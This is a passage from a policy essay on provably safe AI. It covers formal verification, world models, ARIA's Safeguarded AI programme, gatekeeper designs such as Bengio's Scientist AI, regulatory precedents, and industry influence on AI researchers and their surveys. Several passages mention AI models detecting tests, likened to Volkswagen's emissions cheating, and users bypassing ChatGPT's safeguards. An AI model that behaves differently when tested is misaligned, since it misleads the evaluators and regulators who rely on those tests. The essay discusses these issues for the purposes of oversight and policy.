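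Dalrymple and colleagues want proofs because testing can miss flaws. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users bypassed its safeguards within a day of release. A clean test result may only mean that the testers looked in the wrong places, or that the model detected the test. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with the bridges of the 1870s, about a quarter of which collapsed within ten years. Once engineers had a better theory, the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade. But they achieved this without formal proofs, by combining theory with tests and generous safety margins.

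### What the proof would show

Suppose a company wants to sell an AI-controlled insulin pump. Every five minutes, the pump measures a diabetic patient's blood sugar and calculates an insulin dose, which can kill the patient if it is too high.

A proof about the pump needs three things. The world model is a mathematical description of everything outside the pump that matters, such as how quickly insulin lowers blood sugar, how large a meal may be and how far off the sensor may be. It gives ranges because patients differ. The specification states exactly what the pump must not do, for example give a dose that takes blood sugar below 3 millimoles per litre. The verifier is a program that checks the proof. If the proof passes, the pump meets the specification in every situation the world model allows.

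Finding such a proof can be extremely hard, but checking one is easy, because the checker only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a checker of only 300 lines that handles any proof in standard mathematics. An untrusted AI can therefore write the proof, since even a superhuman AI could not get a false theorem past a correct checker.

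The two papers differ on what to do about neural networks, which are too complex to prove much about. Tegmark and Omohundro expect to replace them. AI would discover a good method and write it as ordinary code that comes with its own proof, and chips would run only such code. Dalrymple and colleagues would also accept keeping the network and putting a gatekeeper in front of it, which lets an action through only after the verifier has approved it. They also accept guarantees weaker than a full proof, such as an upper limit on the probability that the system breaks its rule.

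An upper limit of this kind shows how much depends on the world model. Suppose the verifier establishes that, if the model is right, the pump breaks its rule with probability at most one in a billion per decision. At 288 decisions a day, the pump takes about nine and a half years to make a million decisions. A million chances of one in a billion add up to at most 0.1%. But the model may be wrong in a way that matters, perhaps because nobody allowed for a high fever or for a patient who takes up marathon running. If there is a 5% chance of that, and we assume the worst whenever it happens, the total risk is at most:

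5% + 0.1% = 5.1%

A perfect proof would remove only the smaller risk, cutting the total to 5%, while halving the doubt about the model would cut it to 2.6%. The 5% is also a judgement, and nobody has a reliable way to calculate it for a system that deals with the public.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a related formula for a model that could fail at any step. If the model has at most an ε chance of being wrong at each step, a proved rule holds for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)<sup>n</sup>. With ε at one in a million, the pump's rule has at least a 99% chance of holding for 10,000 decisions, or about five weeks, but the guaranteed minimum falls to 37% for a million decisions. They therefore suggest approving a system for a limited time, watching for signs that the model no longer fits, and having a simpler trusted controller ready to take over.

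### What engineers have proved so far

The standard example is seL4, an operating system kernel, the core program that controls what all other programs can access. In 2009, a team in Australia proved that its 8,700 lines of code match a mathematical specification. The proof took about 20 person-years and was more than 20 times as long as the code. Ammann notes in *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a British research programme, that seL4 held up when expert attackers tried to break into real machines that used it, including a helicopter.

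Chip designers have used the same methods. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Formal CHERI* (2022) describes how researchers proved security properties of Arm's Morello, a processor architecture that limits which parts of memory a program can reach. lowRISC's *Groundbreaking Formal Verification Further Enhances the Quality of CHERIoT-Ibex* (2025) reports a proof that a small processor core handles memory as its specification requires, whatever instructions it receives.

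All these proofs assume that the physical chip behaves like its description. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that attackers have broken into verified systems through the hardware. In one such attack, a program reads the same row of memory cells so many times that the electrical disturbance changes data in the next row. The computer is then no longer secure, even though the theorem about its software is still true.

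Neural networks are much harder to prove safe. In 2017 researchers at Stanford studied 45 small networks designed to help drones avoid collisions. They proved, among other things, that if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, a network will not advise "clear of conflict". Each network had 300 artificial neurons that could each be on or off, so in the worst case the proof had to deal with 2<sup>300</sup> combinations. The researchers found ways to rule out most of them at once.

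A frontier model is far beyond the reach of such proofs. Each drone network had about 13,000 parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. OpenAI's GPT-3, now six years old, had 175 billion, about 13 million times as many. The inputs differ even more. The drone network receives five numbers, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, so the researchers could write "straight ahead and approaching" as a range of values. A chatbot can receive any text, and nobody can mark out the dangerous requests in the same way.

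### AI now writes the proofs

Tegmark and Omohundro listed four steps in producing code that carries its own proof: discovering a method, specifying what the code must do, writing the code, and proving that it meets the specification. In 2023 they thought machine learning already did the first step well for many tasks, and that the last two were the really hard ones. They wanted people to keep control of the specification, with help from AI.

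AI has since become very good at the last two steps. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He found the proof with the company's model Claude, and it consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains why people trust a proof that nobody could read in full. A small core program does the checking, and programmers have written versions of it in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others.

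People still had to check that the 17 million lines proved the right statement. According to TASR's *Experti potvrdili dôkaz Riemannovej hypotézy matematika L. Alpögeho*, the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library confirmed that the proof was valid and that its statement was a correct version of the Riemann hypothesis. Checking the statement was fairly easy because mathematicians have agreed for more than 160 years on what the hypothesis means. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had stated it in Lean before anyone had a proof.

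Google DeepMind's work on the messaging app Signal is closer to AI safety, because it concerns software that many people use. In November 2026 the company announced that AI agents had proved key security properties of Signal's encryption code in a four-week project. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that researchers and AI models wrote the specifications together, and that human experts reviewed every one. Agents then wrote the proofs and picked out 1% of the codebase for people to examine. The researchers also put two previously fixed bugs back into a copy of the code, and the agents proved that the faulty versions were insecure. This was a sensible check, since too loose a specification might have allowed the bugs.

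The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, according to Libnanews' *Signal*. Those lines describe what security means and how the processor behaves. They are a small fraction of the total, but still about three times the length of seL4's code, so reviewing them takes a lot of work. The proof also assumes that the basic encryption functions work, and it covers neither the whole app nor the phone. For example, a thief who takes an unlocked phone can read the messages without contradicting any theorem. One of the researchers, Swarat Chaudhuri, said there was "a long distance to go" before the method could cover all the world's software (The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal’s encryption*).

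For policy, this means the effort of proving software secure is becoming a weaker excuse for insecure software. The difficulty has moved to the specification and the world model, where Ammann also places it. Mathematicians and cryptographers can say exactly what they want to prove, but someone who wants a chatbot never to give harmful advice can't, because whether advice does harm depends on who follows it, in what circumstances, and on what counts as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues consider requiring instead that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but checking this would take a reliable way to read a neural network's beliefs.

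Using a simpler rule to stand in for harm creates another problem. Suppose a specification forbids a chatbot from naming any dose above the limit on a medicine's label. This would prevent many accidents, but it would block correct advice to a patient whose doctor has prescribed more, and allow advice to combine two medicines that are deadly together at normal doses. A capable system trying hard to achieve a goal will tend to find such gaps. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to help by suggesting specifications and finding cases where two versions disagree. AI probably will help, but people must then decide which version they meant, and on questions such as assisted dying they will disagree.

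### The critics and the replies

Critics of the two papers argue that proofs apply to symbols, while the worst dangers from AI involve bodies, minds and societies that nobody can describe precisely enough in symbols. For example, engineers used formal verification on the computer that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars in 2021, and could show that the design contained no errors for any permitted input. The proof did not cover the landing itself, which also depended on the parachute, the wind and the ground.

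Proponents of provably safe systems have their best example in biology. Tegmark and Omohundro imagine machines that can't make DNA without a proof that it is safe, and Dalrymple and colleagues have a similar proposal. Proving that a new virus will not harm people would require knowing what it does inside a human body. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. Even a perfect simulation would need accurate starting data. When Google scientists mapped a cubic millimetre of human brain in 2024, about a millionth of the whole, the data filled 1.4 petabytes. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, estimates that the biology needed for such a proof is about a thousand years away.

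Dalrymple and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that a world model can be safe without being precise, as long as it includes everything that might happen. Suppose a factory robot must stop before anyone reaches it. The engineers can assume that nobody moves faster than 12.5 metres a second, slightly quicker than the fastest sprinter on record, without predicting why a worker might run towards the robot. If the arm stops within 0.2 seconds, a sensor line three metres away is far enough, whatever the worker does.

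The cautious assumption works for the robot because it limits the robot's usefulness only slightly. But a DNA model that treated every unfamiliar sequence as possibly harmful would block most useful research. Persuasion poses the same problem, since almost any sentence could mislead somebody. The method therefore suits dangers that engineers can guard against with a safety margin, such as a moving arm or an excessive dose, and helps much less with dangers that arise through biology or conversation.

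A related difficulty concerns software alone. A programmer can prove that a program resists attack by describing how that program should behave. Proving that it never attacks anything else is much harder, because a series of ordinary requests might trigger a flaw in some other system. The proof would need a model of every system the program could reach, including undiscovered flaws. This is probably the most serious objection for people who fear loss of control, because they want a guarantee that an AI won't harm the systems and people around it.

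Supporters reply that defenders should verify the servers, because what an attacker tries matters less if all the important systems are secure. They also say they don't need to verify software in general, because engineers can design new systems to be easy to verify. Both replies are reasonable over a few decades. In the meantime, hospitals and water companies will still be running old software, and people, whom nobody can verify, will still be open to bribery and deception.

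The critics also predicted that AI would give major help only once it was superintelligent, when it would be too late. They were wrong about writing proofs, though they never disputed that AI would get better at proving theorems. They may still be right about modelling people and biology.

Their last objection is that a proof about a machine is of little use unless the machine being inspected is the one the proof describes, and a person using a chatbot over the internet can't tell which model is answering. Tegmark and Omohundro propose chips that erase their secret keys when someone tampers with them. Ammann lists the problem among those that still need research, which seems a fairer description of the current situation.

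### Britain changes course

The largest public test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). David Dalrymple designed it, and Bengio joined as scientific director in August 2024. t3n's *„Nicht in den Abgrund hineinfahren“* reported at the time that the plan was to build a gatekeeper AI to check what other AI systems did in critical industries. ARIA hoped a successful demonstration would persuade governments to let powerful AI operate only through such gatekeepers.

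In April 2025 nine teams began working on applications. One at Oxford wanted AI to coordinate the millions of electric cars, heat pumps and home batteries that Britain's power grid will have to balance. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), grid operators had not adopted this kind of AI because it came without safety guarantees. These operators already wanted proof of safety because they are held accountable for blackouts they cause.

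The programme had set aside £18 million to train specialised AI to write proofs, but by November 2025 Dalrymple expected ordinary frontier models to be able to write them soon. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he says the programme would probably have found no team worth funding, so ARIA stopped the competition and moved the money to tools for writing and checking specifications, models and proofs. Dalrymple later became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann took over the programme.

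Ammann's revised plan, from May 2026, gives a second reason for the change. She and her colleagues now think governments are less likely to agree on a gatekeeper system in time, so they want to make society more resilient instead, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's favoured demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, where connections that once used private wires now run over the internet. The programme ends in late 2027.

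ARIA had hoped that building the method would also win political support. The technical work went better than expected, although general AI companies did much of it. Political support fell short of expectations. A working method may still change governments' minds, but ARIA no longer relies on that happening.

### Bengio's Scientist AI

Bengio has also pursued an approach that uses careful estimates instead of proof. In February 2025, he and others proposed a "Scientist AI" that would have no goals of its own and take no actions in the world. One part would come up with theories that might explain the available data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions, with a probability for each answer. That June, he founded a non-profit, LawZero, to build it.

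A Scientist AI could act as a gatekeeper for other systems. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm, and block it if that probability was too high. Suppose it gives 70% weight to a theory on which an action is harmless and 30% to a theory on which the action has a 10% chance of causing a disaster. The average risk is 3%. A more cautious gatekeeper would use the worst theory it still considers plausible, which gives 10%.

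This approach doesn't require a formal definition of harm, since the system could consider several readings of an ordinary sentence. It also accounts for uncertainty about the world model, which a proof leaves out. However, it doesn't produce a certificate that a small program can check. The estimates are only as good as the neural network that makes them. More computing power should bring them closer to the ideal answer, but a regulator couldn't easily tell how close they were. Dalrymple and colleagues still include the approach in their family of approaches because it can in principle produce a limit on the risk.

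### Should the duty or the method come first?

Many people in industry and government think rules should wait for methods that can satisfy them. Otherwise, as Reuel and colleagues warned, companies may only pretend to comply. Russell and his allies would put the burden of proof on developers first, at least above some level of risk, and expect the methods to follow. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that drug companies pay for clinical trials because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) won't let them sell medicines without them. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark said that AGI without at least quantitative safety bounds should be illegal.

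The comparison with medicines better supports requiring companies to quantify safety, which is Tegmark's minimum, than requiring them to prove it. Clinical trials give statistical evidence about their participants, and the FDA has never asked a company to prove from the laws of chemistry that a drug is safe.

Car exhaust is a better test of whether a rule can force companies to develop a technology. In 1970 the US Congress ordered carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons from new cars by 90% by the 1975 model year, and nitrogen oxides by the same amount a year later, though no car on sale came close to meeting those limits. The companies asked for more time, and the Environmental Protection Agency refused in 1972. After a court told the agency to reconsider, it allowed one more year, with looser limits in the meantime. Even so, most American cars of the 1975 model year had catalytic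 converters, which turn much of the pollution into less harmful gases. The original limit on hydrocarbons took effect in 1980, and the one on carbon monoxide in 1981.

The law worked, though five or six years late. It helped that chemists already knew how to clean exhaust with a catalyst and that an inventor had patented a converter in the 1950s. Lead in petrol ruined the catalyst, so the government required large filling stations to sell unleaded petrol from 1974. Congress had also limited emissions without prescribing a method, which let Honda meet the 1975 limits with a redesigned engine and no converter.

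California tried something similar in 1990, when it required that 2% of the cars the largest carmakers sold there in 1998 have no exhaust emissions. That meant electric cars, whose batteries were then heavy, expensive and quick to run down. In 1996 the state dropped the 1998 requirement. The rule probably kept research going, but it could not produce a good battery by the deadline.

Aviation regulators found a way to impose a safety requirement that nobody could fully prove they had met. A failure that would destroy an airliner must be "extremely improbable", which engineers take to mean less than one in a billion per hour of flight. Demonstrating this by testing alone would take about 114,000 years of flying. Engineers can estimate the probability for mechanical parts by combining the failure rates of separate components, but they can't do this for software. Regulators therefore accept evidence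 that a company designed, reviewed and tested the software by strict methods, and they demand more evidence where a failure would be worse. Since 2011 the industry's standard has also explained how formal proof can replace some of the tests.

These cases favour imposing the duty first, provided that someone can measure compliance and the missing technology is fairly close. Verified software in 2026 looks like the catalytic converter in 1970. The method exists and costs are falling, but most companies don't use it because nobody makes them. A proof that a general chatbot will never cause harm looks more like the electric car battery in 1990, except that nobody has agreed how to measure the result. Requiring that proof now would amount to banning chatbots. Campaigners who would welcome a ban should argue for it openly.

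For general models, legislators could follow aviation's example by requiring companies to show safety now, accepting the best available evidence, and raising the standard as methods improve. The risk is that companies produce impressive paperwork that doesn't establish safety, as they sometimes do in aviation. Test results can also mislead. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in about 11 million diesel cars could detect an emissions test and cut pollution while the test lasted. AI models can also detect tests, so a regulator that relies on tests should seek proofs where possible.

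ARIA's experience gives some support to the other side, since AI learned to write proofs without any law requiring it. Companies wanted to improve this ability because mathematics and code are useful and easy to check. They have much less reason to write an agreed definition of a dangerous instruction to a power grid, since their competitors could use it for free. A legal duty would probably do the most good there, by making companies and regulators pay for these neglected specifications.

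### Systems that could meet the standard now

Regulators could already require proofs for some narrow systems. In most of these, the rule concerns the machine's own behaviour and the world model is small.

| System | A rule that engineers could prove | What people would still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Software that keeps programs apart | No program reads or changes another's data without permission | The hardware, and whoever grants the permissions |
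| Processor core | Every instruction does what the published design specifies | That the factory built the chip as designed |
| Encrypted messaging library | An eavesdropper can't read messages or impersonate a user | The basic encryption functions, the phone and the rest of the app |
| Small controller with a few sensors | The controller never advises "clear of conflict" when an aircraft is straight ahead and approaching | The sensor readings |
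| DNA synthesiser | The machine never makes a sequence on an official list | The list, and that nobody has altered the machine |

Engineers can sometimes replace an unprovable safety rule with a narrower one that they can prove. For example, nobody can prove that a DNA synthesiser will make only harmless DNA, but engineers could prove that its software compares every order with a list of known pathogens and refuses any match. Biologists would have to maintain the list, and someone could still order a dangerous sequence that wasn't on it. Dalrymple and colleagues count such machines among the easier early projects, but they give no example of one that anyone has built.

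Regulators should probably begin where mistakes are hardest to correct. Light Blue Touchpaper explains that a security flaw in a processor architecture appears in every chip that follows the design and is probably impossible to fix once the chips are in use. By contrast, a messaging company can send out a corrected version overnight. Proofs also shouldn't replace ordinary testing. Even lowRISC, which has an interest in promoting its verified processor, says that no single technique is enough.

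Software that keeps programs apart may be the most useful item in the table for AI itself. Its proof applies to any program running inside the barrier, so engineers don't need to understand the AI or predict what it will try. This suits frontier models, whose behaviour nobody can specify. Governments could require verified barriers around the computers on which companies test models for hacking skills, alongside the physical isolation that the October letter's signatories requested. The barrier would not stop the model's answers from misleading the staff who read them, and it would be useless if an engineer gave the model permission to go through it.

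## Do researchers speak independently, and do they agree?

A regulator who wants a proof, a forecast or a safety test checked will probably turn to someone who works for an AI company, used to work for one, or has taken money from one. Politicians who appeal to "the experts" make two assumptions that are each only partly true: that these ties don't affect the advice, and that most experts would give the same advice.

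### Who employs and funds AI researchers

*The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, *Science*, 2023) reports that 21% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2004 and almost 70% in 2020. Companies' share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021.

The flow of graduates has since changed a little. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that 288 new AI PhDs from American and Canadian universities went into industry in 2024, 145 stayed in academia and nine joined governments. In 2022, 280 had gone into industry and only 79 into academia, so industry's share of the three groups fell from 77% to 65%. With graduates who were self-employed, out of work or doing something else included, industry's share in 2024 was 63%, slightly below the 66% that *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) reported for 2019. But these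 figures cover only new graduates. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021) found that companies tended to recruit influential academics, and that specialists in deep learning, the method behind today's models, were much more likely than others to leave academia.

Many researchers who stay at universities also receive company money. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), by Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla, examined professors at four leading universities and found that more than half of those whose funding could be traced had received support from large technology companies. *The Elephant in the Room* (2023) examined people who published at the 2022 meeting of ACL, the main conference on language processing. Among those with enough information online, 66% of professors had received industry funding, and 74% of students had won a company scholarship or done a company internship.

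*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) gives a much lower figure. Companies funded 0.6% of papers at top AI conferences in 1998, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022, and public and non-profit bodies still paid for most research. Both findings can be right, because a professor who once accepted a Google grant counts toward the 66% even if most of their papers had only public funding. The 9% probably also leaves out many papers by companies' own staff, who rarely describe their salary as a grant.

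### How influence works without anyone lying

Suppose a company pays for 40 studies of how well chatbots help doctors, and nobody pays for a study of how often chatbots mislead patients. Every paper may be accurate, but a health minister who reads all 40 will get a flattering picture of chatbots. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) describes several studies that found AI research, especially research with company authors, concentrating on fewer and fewer tasks and methods. Companies may not be the cause, since academics also choose methods because they work. *The De-democratization of AI* (2020) acknowledged that nobody had concrete evidence of how industry's growing presence would change the field's direction.

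Companies also control what researchers can study. They build over 90% of notable models, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, and disclose least about the most capable ones. A university team can usually send questions to such a model and read the answers, but it can't see the training data or repeat the training. Researchers who need more access have to ask the company, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with it.

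Company researchers often need approval to publish. In December 2020 Google told Timnit Gebru, who helped lead its ethical AI team, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of Google employees. She objected and lost her job, though Google said she had resigned. Outside evaluators can face similar limits, as METR did when Anthropic redacted much of its evidence.

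Researchers may also stay quiet to protect their careers or shares. When Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, left OpenAI in 2024, he put nearly $2 million in shares at risk by refusing to promise never to criticise the company, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. The effect is very hard to measure because nobody knows how many others signed such a promise, or how many students hoping for an internship have dropped a critical project.

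### Do safety warnings serve the companies?

Some critics think AI companies benefit from warnings about AI as well as from praise of it. In 2023 Peta Masters of King's College London argued that the leading developers had an interest in exaggerating their products' abilities and dangers to keep control of future decisions. According to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), other researchers pointed out that some signatories of the 2023 open letters ran these companies and could have paused development themselves.

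The argument that safety rules serve the largest AI companies returned when Dario Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September 2026. David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology, told companies to "stop pretending the motivation to slow down is purely altruistic" and said they could simply agree not to build superintelligence (Huang and Isaac, in *Some in Silicon Valley are questioning the calls for an AI slowdown*). The newsletter AI Central argued that a law requiring safety teams, outside evaluators and board committees would cost the largest developers little because they already have them, while smaller rivals would have to build everything from scratch. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American competition regulator, has also described the safety campaign as a way to lock out competitors.

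The economic argument is right that a fixed compliance cost weighs more heavily on smaller companies. If a compulsory audit cost $5 million a year, it would take 0.025% of revenue from a company that earns $20 billion, 1% from one that earns $500 million, and 25% from one that earns $20 million. But legislators can exempt small companies. California's SB 53, for example, applies its main disclosure duties only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

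The same warnings come from people with nothing to sell. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell work at universities, and Geoffrey Hinton gave up a job at Google. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused both of "gambling with our lives". Josh Engels, who had left Google DeepMind the month before, saw a "terrifying chance" of immense harm within five years, according to The Straits Times' *To slow down or not?*. People who give up a well-paid job over a danger probably believe it is real, but they could be wrong, and colleagues who weren't worried had no reason to resign and make headlines.

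Some of the companies' requests would also bind the companies. Amodei wants outside evaluators to have offices, access badges and company laptops, and Anthropic promised to admit them without waiting for a law. *The problem with slowing down AI*, in The Times of Israel, reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. A company that only wanted to burden small rivals would have little reason to invite inspectors in. The motive for a speed limit is less clear, because it would restrain the leading companies but might also help them stay ahead.

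Asking who gains from each provision is more useful than guessing at motives. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would place a real burden on the largest developers by requiring audits twice a year. But Tech Policy Press notes that the draft would also override state laws on AI model development for three years. If states would otherwise have passed stricter rules, the companies could gain more from this clause than they lose from the audits.

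### Remedies and how far they have got

The easiest remedy is disclosure, which shows readers who funded the work but not how far the money affected the result. Governments can hardly exclude everyone with a past grant, since that would rule out about two-thirds of the professors in the ACL study. They could instead require most members of an advisory panel to have no current ties to the industry, and check what those members' organisations do. Bengio and colleagues list reviewers from 18 companies and 30 civil society groups for the 2026 edition of their report. The 30 groups include Nasscom, the trade association of India's technology industry, but no trade unions.

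A second remedy is for governments to provide computing power, so that academics can run large experiments without a company's permission. The US National Science Foundation has run a pilot since 2024, and the European Union is building "AI factories" that researchers can use. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams suggest reserving some of that capacity for repeating experiments many times, which would make results more reliable. But Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *April 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that the Trump administration's budget proposal for 2027 would cut the foundation's funding. Public machines would also fall behind quickly. The computing power used to train notable models has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. If that continues, a public machine that could train such a model today would have about an eleventh of the necessary power in two years.

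Outside testers still have little legal protection. About 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter in 2024 asking for a safe harbour for people who test models' safeguards, but SB 53 did not include one. American prosecutors have had instructions since 2022 not to charge people for good-faith computer security research. Companies can still ban or sue testers, though, and the instructions may not cover someone who tests a chatbot for racial bias.

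Protection for employees has made more progress. In June 2024, 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns. Most American whistleblower laws protect private-sector workers only if they report something illegal, and many of the dangers these employees feared were legal. SB 53 covers lawful dangers, but only those that could cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Someone who had warned that OpenAI's test environment was too weak to contain its agents might not have qualified for protection.

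A federal bill from Senator Chuck Grassley would set a lower bar. It would protect employees of AI companies who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, a standard that already applies to federal workers. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed similar protection in an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Sayidali and colleagues prefer the amendment in some respects because it covers contractors and offers better remedies. Grassley tried to fast-track the original bill in late September, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

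### What researchers agree on

Earlier surveys of AI researchers mostly asked for predictions, but Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues asked about policy in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. In autumn 2019 they contacted 3,030 people who had published at two leading conferences, and 524 replied. Of these, 68% wanted the field to give safety research more priority, and 59% supported reviewing potentially harmful work before publication. While 58% strongly opposed other researchers building lethal autonomous weapons, only 20% strongly opposed work on surveillance tools for intelligence agencies, and 6% strongly opposed work on military logistics. Nearly a third said they would resign or threaten to if their employer worked on lethal autonomous weapons, though this is easier to say in a survey than to do.

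The largest survey since then, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), came from University College London. It invited 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online and analysed 4,260 responses from the summer of 2024. Two-thirds agreed that people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' effects, and more than 65% wanted limits on the text and images that companies use to train models. Majorities also thought that the technology industry had too much say over research priorities and that advanced models should be open source, although the survey did not define "open source". Open-source models could be hard to regulate, because a developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it.

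Researchers were much more optimistic than the British public, but both groups named the same three leading harms: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime.

| | AI researchers, 2024 | British public, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks | 87% | 57% |
| AI's risks outweigh its benefits | 9% | 28% |
| AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives | Under 1% | 36% |
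| Companies should need creators' explicit permission to train on their work | 47% in universities, 43% in industry | 37%, with 25% unsure |

AI researchers and the American public also trust different institutions to shape AI. In 2018, Americans rated their military among the most trustworthy, while the researchers in Zhang and colleagues' survey had little trust in their countries' armed forces and preferred scientific associations and international research bodies. A minister who followed the researchers on military AI would therefore go against many voters.

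### Where researchers split

Researchers disagree most about where AI is heading. In the London survey, 51% thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) was inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% took neither side. People who thought it inevitable were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, and more likely to worry about extinction or losing control of AI. Those who doubted it worried more about hype. Researchers in companies were more likely than others to think the public worried too much about AI's risks, but their views on training data were almost the same as academics'.

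Only 3% of the London respondents named extinction or a similar catastrophe as their greatest worry, and O'Donovan and colleagues conclude from this that the public debate misrepresents the field. They are partly right, but the question asked for only one worry. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance of catastrophe may still worry more about fake news, which already exists. The team also put related answers, such as losing control of AI or the arrival of superintelligence, in separate categories. Adding the closest ones brings the total to about 12% at most, still a minority.

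Other researchers seem far more alarmed. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 leading researchers at companies and universities in August and September 2025. Of the 25, 20 named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. The London survey, by contrast, included anyone who had posted a recent paper. The 25 disagreed about timing and about what governments should do, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company staff.

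Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports on the newest poll, in which the news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers in early October 2026. Nearly 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems, though with so few respondents, chance could move that figure by about ten points either way. About 30% thought it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another third thought it somewhat plausible. Yet nearly half expected AI's long-term effect to be good.

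The American public seems keener than researchers to slow AI down. In a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre in Chicago, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. Researchers who campaign for a slowdown may have more support among voters than among their colleagues. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two polls asked different questions.

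### Who is missing

The field's surveys and letters leave out many people. The London survey was in English, and a quarter of the respondents who named a country worked in the United States. About 17% of the sample worked in low- and middle-income countries, but only roughly 7% worked in ones other than China and India. Men made up 81% of the sample, compared with 91% in the 2019 survey.

Panels have similar gaps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* had a 14-person steering committee. Most members worked in China, Singapore or North America, and none worked in Africa or Latin America. It did bring Chinese and Western scientists together, which few such groups manage. The 2026 letter from AI company staff came mostly from people at American companies. The October letter's 463 signatories came from 34 countries, so most countries had no signatory. The United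 Nations' panel, which allows at most two members of any nationality, is less concentrated in a few countries.

Surveys of AI researchers also miss whole disciplines. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, who objected that a well-known survey did not recruit from the main conferences on AI ethics. She had ignored her own invitation and suspected that busy senior people often do the same. Zhang and colleagues suggested that later surveys include ethicists and social scientists. Their absence matters most for questions such as unfair hiring software, which people in those fields have studied for years.

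### What a government should do when experts disagree

Research can narrow disagreements that are about facts. Suppose one expert sees a 56% chance that AI will soon triple the pace of its own development, and another sees 7%. They may disagree about whether AI will match the best human researchers, or about what would happen if it did. If both think a match would lead to such a speed-up 70% of the time, the first must put the chance of a match at 80% and the second at 10%. Testing AI against human researchers would therefore settle most of their dispute. METR (2025) tried this approach with the Forecasting Research Institute, asking eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters what they would predict after various hypothetical test results. If the answers stay far apart whatever the result, officials know they need a different test.

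Other disagreements are about values, which no test can settle. Whether a company should need an artist's permission before training on a painting depends partly on facts, such as how much artists lose, but mostly on what people think creators are owed. A legislature has to decide that, perhaps after hearing from a panel of ordinary citizens.

The proposed 60-day wait before a company uses a new model to improve the next one raises two questions: how much risk the wait would remove (a question of fact) and whether that is worth delaying a new medicine by two months (a question of value). An expert may call a rule unnecessary just because they can tolerate more risk, so a minister should ask experts for their risk estimates and their recommendations separately.

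Counting how many researchers hold each view is a poor way to judge the risk from biological weapons or loss of control. Most people who publish AI papers have never studied either, so a survey of the whole field is better evidence of its mood than of those dangers. Specialists know more, but people who fear a danger are more likely to choose to study it. Officials can partly correct for this by asking specialists what result would change their minds, and by publishing the views of those who disagree, such as Yann LeCun, who did not sign the October letter.

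Politicians also tend to choose experts who suit them. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* describes a study of the scientific papers that American congressional committees and think tanks cite. Only 5% of the papers were cited by both the Democratic and Republican sides. If the same happens with AI, each party could follow "the experts" and reach opposite conclusions. It would help if both parties chose the questions for a shared panel before they knew the answers.

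### What would show capture

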